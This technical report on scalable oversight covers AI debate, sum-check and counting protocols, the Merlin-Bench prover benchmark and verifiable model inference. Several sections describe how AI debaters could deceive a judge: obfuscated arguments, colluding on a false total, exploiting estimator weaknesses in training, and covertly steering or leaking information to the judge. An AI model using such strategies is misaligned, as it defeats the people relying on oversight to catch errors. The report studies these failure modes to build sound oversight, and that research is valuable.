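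None of this helps if Bob can't find the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, and the debaters must be able to produce all of it. Its follow-up, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, considers what happens when an AI system has learned to reach the answer by shortcuts that people can't check. The version that people can check may then be far too long to write out. If Alice writes only a short version and expands the one step that Bob disputes, Bob may not know which step to dispute. For example, she could divide the possible factors of a large number into many intervals and claim that none contains a factor, and Bob would have to search them all to find a false claim.

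The same post suggests a way to expose this bluff. Bob secretly multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given interval. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she only pretends to know. This works only if she can't distinguish his number from the real one and he can make a problem whose answer he knows. The post describes a puzzle based on a cryptographic hash function for which he can't make such a problem, so the method doesn't work in general. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in 2026 avoids obfuscated arguments, but only for claims that a few wrong answers can't overturn, which excludes exact counts.

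### Somebody has to argue for the truth

The halving debate protects the judge from a false total only if Bob wants to expose it. Irving and colleagues didn't require either debater to lie or disagree, and hoped that competition would make telling the truth the best strategy. But if both debaters support a false total, the judge can't notice. A similar problem arises after training, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the debate should then run without human judges. Users would trust Alice's answer as long as Bob didn't object, so they would accept any error he failed to report.

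Chen and colleagues find the assumption that one debater is truthful "particularly concerning". In 2026 they developed methods that use a single prover instead, but these need other assumptions, about either the computation or the oracle.

Training is supposed to make Bob a truthful opponent by rewarding him whenever he exposes a lie. Irving and colleagues worried that training might instead cycle between honesty and lying. If Alice becomes honest, Bob gets no practice at finding lies and may forget how, and then Alice can gain by lying again. Two papers from 2026 add support for this kind of worry.

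Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that training may never find a winning honest strategy, even when one exists. In their model, the debaters have to learn the judge's rule from the verdicts, without seeing the correct answers. For some problems, debaters who compete never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate make only a fixed number of mistakes. But relying on cooperation means assuming the debaters act in good faith, which debate was meant to make unnecessary.

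Wrong verdicts can also multiply the learner's mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k if the judge is wrong k times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer in all but k cases, the number of mistakes can stay close to k.

In the other paper, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained systems to play a prover–estimator game. In this newer form of debate, one side divides a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Honesty is the best strategy in theory, but the systems learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information. The halving debate has different rules and may be easier to learn, but it also relies on training to produce the strategy that is good in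 theory.

A truthful winner may still have other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states probabilities. She can alter her figures slightly without losing, and over many rounds these changes can give the judge a good deal of information about an unrelated matter of her choosing. In an exact count, an honest Alice can't do this because each half has only one correct number. Bob still has some freedom, because he loses to an honest Alice whichever halves he names. He can therefore use his ten choices to decide which of the 1,000 papers the expert will read.

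## Language-model agents run the counting protocols: the Merlin-Bench experiment

The completeness theorems assume an honest prover who never makes a mistake. Merlin-Bench, which Shu and colleagues published in 2026, measures how close current AI systems come to this. In the benchmark, language-model agents try to prove true claims to a verifier, which is an ordinary computer program. (Complexity theorists often call the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur.) Two of the benchmark's tasks use the sum-check protocol and the hashing protocol for set size.

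### One attempt in ten minutes

The benchmark has 100 cases from 15 families of problems. In 36 cases, the agent only has to find and submit a witness. Another 24 require a file that an existing tool can check, such as a proof in Lean. The other 40 require a conversation in which the agent answers random challenges. Seven of these use sum-check, six use hashing, and the remaining 27 come from four other families, including one in which the agent has to tell scrambled networks apart.

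An agent is a language model with software that lets it write and run programs. It receives the problem, a description of the protocol and a small program for sending messages to the verifier. It has 600 seconds in total, including time spent reading the instructions and waiting for replies. A single rejection ends the attempt. The agent also fails if it breaks the rules on computer use, even if the verifier accepts its proof.

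An honest sum-check prover normally has to work through exponentially many strings, so every sum-check case has a hidden shortcut. Another AI agent searched the mathematical literature for structures that make hard problems easy, then wrote programs that generate such problems and disguise the structure. Shu and colleagues kept a case only if OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol could finish it in time when given the structure and a reference solution, and at least one weaker model failed without them. The scores therefore depend heavily on this filter and don't estimate how often agents would succeed at counting problems in general. The filter may also have favoured Sol over its competitors, because it removed any case that Sol couldn't finish even with that help.

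### Sums over at least 2^288 assignments

In each sum-check case, the agent must compute a weighted count. The case has between 288 and 400 yes/no variables and a collection of small tables, each of which gives a number for every setting of a few of the variables. The weight of a full assignment is the product of the numbers the tables give for it, and the weighted count is the sum of the weights of all the assignments. If the tables contained only 0s and 1s, this sum would be an ordinary count of the assignments that get a 1 from every table.

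One case uses a cylindrical grid with 30 rings of six points and 354 links between neighbouring points. The agent has to add up the weights of every set of links in which no two share a point. There are 2^354 sets of links in total, but a program can work along the cylinder one ring at a time. It needs only 2^6 = 64 running totals, one for each combination of points in the current ring that already have a link.

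The agent isn't told that there is a cylinder. The generator shuffles the variables and tables and swaps 0 and 1 for some of the variables, so the agent has to work out the shape by checking which variables share a table.

Other cases have different shortcuts. In the simplest case, each table covers two variables, and each entry is the product of one number from each variable. If x contributes 1 or 2 and y contributes 2 or 3, the entries are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their sum is (1 + 2)(2 + 3) = 15. The sum over all 2^384 assignments then becomes a product of 384 two-term sums. In another case, only two of the 2^360 assignments have nonzero weight.

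Once the agent has the total, it must prove it in up to 400 rounds. No variable occurs in more than five tables, so each message is a polynomial of degree at most 5, sent as six coefficients. The agent may choose the order of the variables, which lets it work along the cylinder, but it can't finish a message until it receives the previous random point. A 400-round proof leaves at most 1.5 seconds per round, even if the agent spends no time on anything else.

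All arithmetic is modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, about 2.3 × 10^18. The soundness error is at most 2,000/(2^61 − 1), which is below 2^−50. This prime is large enough to catch a wrong answer but too small to establish the actual total. In the case with 384 variables, every assignment has a weight of at least 1, so the total is at least 2^384, and the verifier checks only the total's remainder modulo the prime. A prime of about 4,700 bits would certainly be large enough to establish the total. The protocol would be the same, but the arithmetic would be slower.

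A case from another family does establish an exact count, the number of ordered pairs of points in a 16-point network that have a path from the first point to the second. Each point counts as connected to itself. The count is at most 256, so its remainder is the count itself. An ordinary program can find it almost instantly, but proving it with the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum takes 513 messages, because the proof works backwards through a circuit with 28 layers. One layer contains 262,144 gates, nearly all of which have no effect on the answer. The prover must still account for them, because the value at a random point depends on every gate in the layer.

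### A circuit with many different outputs

In the six hashing cases, the agent's task is to show that a circuit has many different outputs. If the inputs are items and the outputs are slots, this means proving a lower bound on the number of occupied slots. Each case sets a number T, and the protocol distinguishes circuits with at least 16T different outputs from those with T or fewer.

The verifier sends 128 random hash challenges at once. For each one, the agent must return an input whose output has the required hash value, and it passes if at least 64 answers are correct. There are 4T possible hash values. If the circuit has at least 16T outputs, each challenge has an answer with probability at least 4/5, so the agent can expect to answer about 102 or more. If the circuit has T outputs or fewer, that probability is at most 1/4, so the agent can answer at most 32 on average. The soundness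 error is below 2^−23, and an honest prover fails with probability below 10^−10.

These circuits are tiny. One reads 12 bits, keeps the first three 1s in a secret order and changes any others to 0. It has 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 possible outputs. T is 16, so a successful proof shows only that there are more than 16. The agent could have shown this by listing 17 inputs with different outputs, and the verifier could have found all 299 outputs by trying the 4,096 inputs. No circuit in this family has more than 12 input bits. A pass shows that an agent can follow the protocol, but it is no evidence that the agent could search a large set. It also doesn't prove a pigeonhole claim, which would require an upper bound on the number of outputs.

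### Scores on all 40 multi-round cases

Shu and colleagues report the following scores for the cases that require a conversation.

| Model | Agent software | Passes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Codex | 24 |
| Claude 5 Opus | Claude Code | 18 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | Claude Code | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek Harness | 12 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Codex | 10 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Codex | 9 |
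| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Codex | 9 |
| GLM 5.3 | Codex | 9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Codex | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Codex | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 3 |

Over three runs, Sol averaged 21.0 with a standard deviation of 2.6, so 24 is on the high side. The agent software may matter too, since DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12 cases with one program and 7 with another.

There are no published pass rates for the separate families. The sum-check and hashing tasks account for 13 of the 40 cases, so Sol could have scored 24 without passing any of them. The most direct evidence about counting comes from the filter, which admitted each of those 13 cases only after Sol had completed it with access to the hidden structure and a reference solution. An agent can therefore complete these protocols when it has a worked solution, but how often any model finds the method itself on the counting tasks is unknown.

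### Wrong methods and protocol mistakes

Sol failed 16 of the 40 cases in the run that Shu and colleagues analysed. In eight of them it had a suitable method but didn't complete the proof, and in the other eight it never found one. The weaker GPT-5.6-Terra failed 31 cases and had no adequate method in 24 of them.

The analysis separately counts practical errors, such as sending a badly formatted message, losing track of the verifier's challenges or breaking a rule on computer use. These errors can occur whether or not the method is right. Sol made them in 7 of its 40 runs and Terra in 18.

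Shu and colleagues then gave Terra three kinds of help on the same 40 cases:

- Advice on managing the session, such as saving every reply and leaving time to submit, raised its score from 9 to 14.
- A general method for each family left the score at 9. Terra lacked an adequate method in 18 cases instead of 24, but it failed with a suitable method in 13 cases instead of 7.
- A description of how the particular problem was built, together with the general method and a strategy for the case, raised the score to 22.

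For the cylinder, the third kind of help gave the grid's dimensions and recommended working along it. Terra's scores barely changed when it repeated the benchmark without help (9.3 ± 0.6), so chance is unlikely to explain the rise to 22. Terra could evidently carry out many proofs once it knew which shortcut to look for. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well an agent recognizes a disguised problem, and an agent that already knows where its counting problem came from may not need this skill.

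Because of these failures, a sum-check rejection can mean either that the total is false or that the prover made a mistake. If mistakes are common, a rejection is weak evidence of a lie, and a judge who treated it as proof would often rule against an honest debater. The mistakes don't make an accepted proof less reliable.

Merlin-Bench allows one attempt, but a judge could let the prover start again with new random points. Ten attempts increase the soundness error at most tenfold, so it stays below 10^−14 for these sum-check cases. Retries would help with formatting errors and lost messages, but not if the agent has no workable method.

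### True claims and no opponent

The benchmark tests whether agents can prove true claims, and no agent has to defend a false one. In the sum-check task the agent states the total itself, so it may claim a wrong total by accident, which the verifier will almost certainly reject. The experiment doesn't test protection against deliberate deception, and relies on the mathematical proofs of soundness for that.

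Shu and colleagues propose a harder version in which an agent tries to prove both a claim and its negation in separate sessions, and scores only if the verifier accepts exactly one of the two proofs. Nobody would need to know the answer in advance, so the benchmark could include open problems. None of the published scores use this version.

The experiment also has no second debater, so it doesn't test whether an opponent would find the false half of a disputed count, or whether a dishonest debater could hide an error from both sides. The verifier is a program that can evaluate every table and circuit, so no case requires a person to judge whether an item belongs in the set.

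The shortcuts further limit what can be inferred from the scores about formal counts. An agent that can add up weights along a cylinder may be as unable as any other program to count the solutions of a 300-variable formula with no useful structure. The results are more relevant to counts that somebody already knows how to compute, where the remaining difficulty is proving the answer to a judge who cannot repeat the work.

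No Merlin-Bench scores seem to be available for models newer than those in the table, and other benchmarks are an imperfect substitute. Vals AI's *ProofBench*, for example, tests whether models can write mathematical proofs that compile in Lean, but the models don't have to answer random challenges partway through. Agents that did well on the rest of Merlin-Bench also tended to do well on its 24 cases that use Lean and similar tools (rank correlation 0.83), but there were large exceptions. Claude 5 Sonnet had the best score on those 24 cases, with 19 passes to Sol's 14, but it passed only 13 of the 40 multi-round cases, while Sol passed 24.

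## The items counted depend on human judgment, which has no polynomial

In Merlin-Bench, the verifier could always finish a sum-check proof because it had the tables that defined the sum. A judge who wants to know how many of 1,000 papers support a claim has only an expert who can read a paper and say yes or no. Sum-check then runs normally until the last step, where the judge has to evaluate a polynomial but can't.

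### No paper is numbered (10, 3, 7)

Suppose that, of eight papers numbered 000 to 111, the expert would say yes to 010, 011, 101, 110 and 111. This is the toy set again, but no formula now describes it. A prover who can predict all eight verdicts can still build a polynomial that equals 1 on the five supporting papers and 0 on the other three. The simplest is x2 + x1x3 − x1x2x3, the reduced form of the toy formula's polynomial g. Mathematicians call it the multilinear extension of the verdicts because no variable has a power above 1. So human judgment does, strictly speaking, have a polynomial, but nobody can evaluate it for the judge.

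If the random numbers are 10, 3 and 7, the judge needs the polynomial's value at (10, 3, 7). The expert can't help, because no paper has that number. The value depends on both the expert's verdicts and how someone numbered the papers. Here it is 57 modulo 97. If we swapped the first two bits of every paper's number, it would be 15, even with the same papers and verdicts.

The judge could compute the polynomial's value from the verdicts by adding up the weights of the supporting papers. A paper's weight is the product of three factors, one for each bit of its number. The factor is r if the bit is 1 and 1 − r if it is 0, where r is the random number chosen for that bit. Unless one of the random numbers is 0 or 1, every weight is nonzero, so the judge needs every verdict. But a judge who has every verdict can count the supporting papers directly.

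Taking the prover's word for the value doesn't work either. Compare an honest proof that five papers support the claim with a dishonest proof that six do:

| Step | Honest proof of 5 | Dishonest proof of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 + X | 3 |
| Round 2 | 10 − 8Y | 1 + Y |
| Round 3 | 3 − 20Z | 3 − 2Z |
| Claimed value at (10, 3, 7) | 57 | 86 |

Both pass the check in every round. The dishonest prover has given a correct proof about a different set, which also contains 001. That paper's weight is (1 − 10)(1 − 3)(7) = 126, or 29 modulo 97, which is the difference between 57 and 86. A judge who could evaluate the polynomial would notice the difference at once, but the expert's verdicts on a few papers probably won't reveal it.

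### Changing one verdict

No protocol with a single prover, even one that avoids field points, can reliably check an exact count if the judge learns about the items only by asking for verdicts and asks about far fewer items than there are. The reason is much the same as for upper bounds.

Suppose that exactly N of M items pass, and that an honest prover convinces the judge of this with probability c. The judge asks for at most q verdicts. Now suppose we reverse the expert's verdict on one of the M items, chosen at random. The count becomes N + 1 or N − 1, so "exactly N" is false. A dishonest prover answers every message as the honest prover would have before the change. The conversation can go differently only if the judge asks about the altered item. Since we picked that item at random, this happens with probability at most q/M. The judge therefore accepts the false claim with probability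 at least c − q/M.

With 1,000 papers and 20 queries, a judge who always accepts the honest proof will accept the false one at least 98% of the time. Reducing this soundness error to even 1/3 would require at least 667 queries.

The argument works for a conversation of any length and a judge with any amount of computing power, whether or not the judge's coin tosses are secret. It also works when there are several provers who all want the claim accepted. Cryptography alone doesn't help, because the dishonest prover needs no more computing power than the honest one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites several similar results. These rule out efficient checking of arbitrary computations with an oracle, even when only efficient provers can cheat. The paper's own protocol has a single prover and covers only computations that a small share of wrong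 verdicts can't affect.

The argument doesn't apply to a formula, because a judge who has read the formula would notice the change. It also doesn't apply to the halving debate, because Bob would lead the judge to the altered verdict.

### Almost every oracle causes the same trouble

Chang, Chor and colleagues proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992) that IP = PSPACE fails relative to a random oracle. If coin tosses decide which strings an oracle accepts, then with probability 1 there are claims that a polynomial-memory program can settle by querying the oracle but that no single prover can prove to an efficient verifier. The oracle that Fortnow and Sipser constructed in 1988 is therefore typical, even though they designed it to defeat interactive proofs.

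Their proof also changes one item. It asks whether the number of accepted n-bit strings is odd, which a program can find out by counting them. Reversing any one verdict reverses the answer. A polynomial-time verifier can query only a tiny fraction of the 2^n strings, so there must be some string it rarely queries. The oracles can be grouped in pairs that differ only on that string, and in nearly every pair the verifier is wrong for at least one of the two. For large n, any particular verifier is therefore wrong for at least a third of all oracles. A valid proof system must be right at every length, and the probability of that is zero. Verifiers are programs, which can be listed one after another, so the probability that any of them works is also zero.

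Chang and colleagues show that some coNP claims have no interactive proof relative to a random oracle either, and they extend their results to several provers who can't communicate. They also define a variant of IP that does equal PSPACE relative to every oracle. In this variant, the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, by any margin. That margin can be too small for a judge to detect by repeating the test.

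The title of the 1992 paper refers to a conjecture by Charles Bennett and John Gill that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without an oracle. IP = PSPACE is a counterexample, so theorists became more cautious about using oracles to predict what ordinary computers can do. The theorem applies more directly to AI debate, because a judge who relies on an expert actually has an oracle.

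The one-item argument applies even though an expert's verdicts aren't random. It applies whenever the judge can't rule out a single unexpected verdict, and there is usually no way to rule one out without reading the papers. If the verdicts followed a known pattern, though, a few of them might reveal the rest.

### The rule that results must relativize

In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, turned this into a rule of thumb. According to Guan and colleagues, the team considers a result about interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. Debate meets this standard, but ordinary sum-check does not.

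The team calls the rule a heuristic, partly because it hasn't defined exactly what a non-relativizing result is. Somebody may find a useful exception, which the team would welcome because methods that don't relativize are often more powerful. The rule is meant for messy settings in which something like a person does the checking, and other methods may work where a mathematically defined check is available. Relativizing is also not enough to make a protocol useful. Giving everyone the same oracle represents the limits of human judgment but not those of the AI systems, which may be unable to explain how they reached an answer.

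Li and colleagues prove that their debate protocol is about as efficient as possible when the debaters and the judge can only query human judgment, so any large improvement would require assuming more about the judgments. The same is true of exact counts with a single prover. Three assumptions look promising: that someone can evaluate the missing polynomial, that a known program can replace the expert, and that approximate answers are good enough.

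### Supplying the missing polynomial

The most direct solution is to assume that the judge can query the oracle's low-degree extension as well as the oracle. In the last step of sum-check, the verifier then queries the extension for the missing values and finishes the proof as usual. Aaronson and Wigderson introduced this assumption in *Algebrization* (2008) to study which theorems sum-check and related methods can prove. They say that a result such as IP = PSPACE "algebrizes" if it still holds when the verifier can query the extension and the original computation can query only the ordinary oracle.

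This is a strong assumption. If the extension is multilinear, a single query with every variable set to 1/2 is enough to compute the count, as with the reduced form of g. Aaronson and Wigderson credit this observation to Juma, Kabanets, Rackoff and Shpilka. In arithmetic modulo 97, 1/2 is 49, since 2 × 49 = 98. The extension of the eight verdicts equals 37 at (49, 49, 49), and 8 × 37 = 296, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the count is 5. A judge with access to this extension wouldn't need a prover. Sum-check is still useful if the available extension has higher degree, since its value at that point may not give the count.

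Chen and colleagues use a low-degree oracle to check a whole computation with one query. It works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every query and answer.
2. It builds a polynomial G that gives the first query at 1, the second at 2 and so on, and another polynomial F that gives the answers in the same way. At every other point, F must equal the oracle's value at G.
3. It commits to both polynomials, which means sending short strings that fix them so that it can't change them later.
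4. It proves that the computation gives the claimed result with these queries and answers.
5. The judge picks a random field point u. The prover supplies G(u) and F(u), with proofs that they match the commitments, and the judge asks the oracle whether its value at G(u) is F(u).

If any recorded answer is wrong, F differs from the correct polynomial. With 1,000 queries and an oracle polynomial of degree 1,000, the two can agree at no more than a million points. In a field with at least 2^128 elements, the probability that they agree at a random point is at most about 3 × 10^−33. Checking a random point is therefore almost certain to catch a single wrong answer, even if the final result depends on every answer being right. The method relies on cryptography, so it protects the judge only from provers with limited computing power.

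The last query is at an arbitrary field point, so someone must be able to compute the extension's value there. The owner of a database can do this by taking a weighted sum of the records. A judge who trusts the owner then needs one number instead of a million records. If the data is public, the owner can publish a commitment that anyone with a copy can recompute. Then even an untrusted prover can supply values of the extension, with proofs that they match the commitment. But someone has to read all the data to check that the commitment is to the right database. A judge who needs only one count might as well count the items during that reading, so a commitment is most useful when people will ask many questions about the same data.

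If a person decides which items count, the judge would have to collect a verdict on every item before anyone could evaluate the extension. Chen and colleagues describe their protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn. Suppose an expert accepts a paper exactly when it has at least two of three features a, b and c. The polynomial ab + bc + ac − 2abc then gives every verdict, and the judge can evaluate it at any point. But if the expert makes an exception for one paper, the polynomial's count is wrong by one. By the one-item argument, checking a few verdicts can't establish that there are no exceptions.

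Signatures are a more practical kind of structure. If the expert digitally signs each verdict, a prover can collect the signed verdicts and give a short proof that it has one for every paper and that 620 of them are yes. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites an earlier result that signatures make such short proofs possible for a random oracle. The paper shows that, for any oracle that leaves secure hash functions intact, the proof can also be made to reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The one-item argument fails here because a prover would have to forge a signature to pretend that the expert gave the opposite verdict. Signatures would help with verdicts that people have already given, such as referees' reports, but they don't reduce the number of papers an expert has to read.

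### Counting a model's verdicts

If the judge lets a language model decide which papers support the claim, the membership test becomes a program. Running the model mostly means multiplying and adding known numbers called weights. Once everyone agrees on the weights and the exact question to ask, a prover can use sum-check to show that each verdict was calculated correctly.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that does this for models with about 32 billion weights. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, which sum-check can verify. The proof works back from the model's output, replacing claims about each layer with claims about the layer before. The final claims are about the values, at random field points, of polynomials that represent the weights and intermediate results. The prover can prove these values because it has committed to the polynomials, but a person has no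 equivalent list of weights to commit to.

The program has to give exactly the same result every time. Ordinary language models use rounded decimals, and the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware or when it processes a different number of requests at once. Sable therefore converts the model to use only whole numbers. It does its basic arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2 billion, so the proof must also show that intermediate results never get large enough to be confused with one another. The random points come from a much larger field, which helps keep the soundness error tiny. If the model chooses its words at random, the random seed depends on a number that the client supplies, so a prover can't keep requesting new verdicts until it gets a favorable one.

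In Solberg's tests, proving a text of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 English words) with Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB long, and an ordinary processor core takes 19 seconds to check it. At that rate, proving verdicts on 1,000 papers of this length would take about 26 hours and cost $64. The proofs would take up about 132 GiB, and checking them would take more than five hours. The judge would then only have to add up the verdicts. For 1,000 texts four times as long, proving would take four to five days.

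For many judges, the proofs wouldn't be worth producing. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the model's answer, so the model itself needs only about two seconds per paper. A judge with the same hardware could repeat all 1,000 verdicts in a little over half an hour, and in a halving debate the judge would have to repeat only one. The proofs make more sense when the judge can't run the model or its owner wants to keep the weights secret. Sable isn't designed to hide weights, but Solberg describes another system from 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve, that does, with proofs of about 18.8 MB. By default, each proof checks only the one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. One token is enough for a yes or no, but most papers are much longer than 1,024 tokens.

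The computation needed for such proofs has been falling quickly. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported in February that proving a language model's answer still took thousands of times as long as producing it. Those proofs also hide information, which Sable's do not, so the figures aren't directly comparable. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for proving a language model's entire computation.

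### When the model and the expert disagree

A proof of this kind establishes how many papers the model accepts, which may differ from the number the expert accepts. Suppose they disagree on a proportion e of the M papers. The difference between their counts is the number of papers only the model accepts minus the number only the expert accepts, so it is at most e × M. It reaches that maximum when one of them accepts all the disputed papers, and it is zero when each accepts half of them.

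If the model accepts 620 of 1,000 papers and disagrees with the expert on 5%, the expert's count could be anywhere from 570 to 670. Reducing the proof's soundness error doesn't narrow this range. Even one disagreement makes an exact count wrong unless another cancels it out. A pigeonhole claim has the same weakness. If there are 600 slots, at least two of the model's 620 accepted papers would have to share one, but the expert might have accepted only 570.

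The judge can estimate e by asking the expert about a random sample of papers, and can correct the total if the sample shows that the model accepts too many or too few. Suppose the expert reads 100 of the 1,000 papers, and the model disagrees with the expert on 5% of all the papers, wrongly accepting as many as it wrongly rejects. The corrected count will typically be off by about 21 papers, compared with 46 if the judge ignored the model and extrapolated from the expert's 100 verdicts. Using the certified count therefore gives a more accurate total for the same amount of expert time, but that total is still an estimate.

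This assumes the disagreements in the sample are representative. If the weights are public, a debater can try different wordings until the model accepts a paper that no expert would. An error rate measured on ordinary papers is little evidence of how the model will do on papers written to fool it. The judge should therefore fix the list of papers before the debaters know which model will read them, or have the expert sample from the list the debaters use.

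The whole-number version of the model is another source of disagreement. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, its most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. Many of the differences may be harmless, since several words can often continue a sentence equally well. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Neither result shows how often a yes/no verdict on a paper would change, so the judge should measure e with the version that will do the counting.

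### Sum-check with rounded numbers

Human verdicts are often uncertain, so a version of sum-check that tolerates small errors sounds promising. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues developed one in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* for calculations with real numbers, where computers have to round. In each round, the prover's values at 0 and 1 only have to add up to the current claim within some tolerance. Both parties use ordinary rounded arithmetic, and in one version the random points are decimals between 0 and 1.

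Rounding gives a dishonest prover a new way to cheat, because with real numbers the error in a false claim can shrink from round to round. In a finite field, a false claim can only stay false or become true. Suppose the prover claims that the toy set has six members and sends 2 + 2X instead of 2 + X. At a random point r1 between 0 and 1, its claim is too high by r1. In the next two rounds it can add r1Y and then r1r2Z to the honest polynomials and still pass the checks exactly. Its last claim is wrong by r1r2r3, which is 1/8 on average. After ten rounds the average error would be 1/1,024, so the tolerance has to be much smaller than the smallest error that the judge wants to catch.

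Bitan and colleagues prove that the judge can still detect a large enough error. They use the fact that if a low-degree polynomial is large somewhere in an interval, it can be close to zero on only a small part of that interval. For real numbers, they bound the error that might go undetected by the rounding error times a factor that can grow exponentially with the product of the number of variables and the degree. Computing with more digits compensates for this growth. Since a count is a whole number, an approximate total determines it exactly if the error is below 1/2.

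The protocol still requires a low-degree polynomial. An expert could give paper 101 a score of 0.7 instead of a yes, and the protocol could add up such scores if someone supplied the scores' extension. But the last step requires the extension's value at a point such as (0.3, 0.8, 0.5), and no paper has that number for the expert to score.

The judge could estimate this value by drawing papers at random and asking the expert for a verdict on each. Each draw makes the first bit of the paper's number 1 with probability 0.3, the second with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.5. The multilinear extension's value at (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) is the probability that the expert says yes to a paper drawn this way. But numbering 1,000 papers takes ten bits, and after ten rounds a count that is wrong by one may leave an error of only about 1/1,024. Detecting an error that small would take hundreds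 of thousands of draws, whereas the expert could settle the exact count by reading each of the 1,000 papers once.

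## Most published papers support a claim: counts with a wide or a narrow margin

An expert who reads all 1,000 papers can find the exact count, but the judge often doesn't need it. In Li and colleagues' example, a statistical model is justified if most of the correct published papers in a field support it, whether the count is 600 or 601. The important quantity is the margin, the distance between the count and the threshold at which the conclusion would change. When the margin is wide, a judge can check a majority claim by asking the expert about a few papers.

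### Bob checks Alice's labels

Suppose there are 900 papers and Alice claims that most of them support the model. She labels every paper, marking 600 as supporting and 300 as not. If her claim is false, at most 450 papers really support the model, so at least 150 of the 600 "supporting" labels are wrong. Each paper she wrongly marked as not supporting raises that minimum by one, because it counts toward the 450.

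Bob picks one of the 600 papers at random and the expert reads it. If the claim is false, its label is wrong with probability at least 1/4, in which case Alice loses. Bob doesn't have to know which labels are wrong, so he can counter obfuscated arguments, which defeat him in the halving debate because there he has to find the error himself.

The method works much less well if Alice marks 50 papers out of 99. One wrong label is then enough to overturn the majority, and Bob finds it with probability only 1/50. For such cases, Li and colleagues add a rule that Alice loses if her conclusion depends too heavily on a few labels. To apply the rule to conclusions other than majority votes, they need a general measure of how fragile a conclusion is.

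### Fractional block sensitivity

Call a set of labels a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. In the 900-paper example, any 150 of the "supporting" labels form a sensitive block. Now give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one label have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that all the blocks together can have:

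maximize Σ w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 and, for every label i, Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain i.

In the example, we can divide the 600 labels into four groups of 150 and give each group a weight of 1. This is allowed because no label is in two groups, and the total weight is 4.

We can show that no other choice does better by putting weights on the labels. We give each label i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that every sensitive block contains a total weight of at least 1, and make the sum of all the t_i as small as possible. Giving each of the 600 labels a weight of 1/150 and the others zero meets this condition, because every sensitive block contains at least 150 of the 600. The sum is again 4. The total weight on the blocks can never exceed the total weight on the labels, so both choices are optimal. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the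 two problems as packing blocks and hitting them. They are dual linear programs, so their optimal values always agree.

Bob also uses the weights to sample, picking each label with probability proportional to its weight. Here, that makes each of the 600 equally likely.

The measure is "fractional" because a block can have a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose Alice marks five of seven papers as supporting the claim, so that two wrong labels among the five would overturn the majority. The five labels contain only two separate pairs, so using whole weights gives a total of 2. Arranging the labels in a ring and giving each of the five neighbouring pairs a weight of 1/2 gives the correct value, 2.5.

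For a majority claim about q papers, let s be the share that Alice marks as supporting. She marks sq papers, and at least (s − 1/2)q of those labels must be wrong if the claim is false. The fractional block sensitivity is the first number divided by the second:

s/(s − 1/2).

| Share marked as supporting | Labels that must be wrong, out of those marked as supporting | Fractional block sensitivity |
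|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.55 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 0.51 | 2.0% | 51 |

On a short list, we have to round the number of papers Alice is wrong about up to a whole number. With 50 papers marked out of 99, the formula gives 100, but that assumes she is wrong about half a paper. Rounding the half up to one gives 50.

The same measure applies to the other claims in this report. "At least one paper supports the model" has a value of 1 if Alice marks a paper as supporting, because Bob can check that witness directly. "Exactly 620 of 1,000 papers" has a value of 1,000, because any wrong label refutes it. A pigeonhole claim lies between these extremes. If Alice identifies 620 items for 600 slots, 20 wrong labels would remove the guaranteed collision, so the value is 620/20 = 31. With 1,200 items for the same 600 slots, the value would be 2.

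### A debate with several levels

If an expert cannot judge a whole paper at once, Alice can argue that the paper is sound because most of its analyses are, and that an analysis is sound because most of its steps are. Li and colleagues' protocol handles such arguments one level at a time. The parties agree in advance on a rule for drawing a conclusion from smaller claims and on a limit ρ for the rule's fractional block sensitivity.

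1. Alice splits her current claim into smaller claims and says whether each one is true. If her answers don't lead to the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity at those answers. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, using the optimal label weights, and Alice's answer to it becomes the current claim.
4. After d levels, the expert judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if the expert agrees with her.

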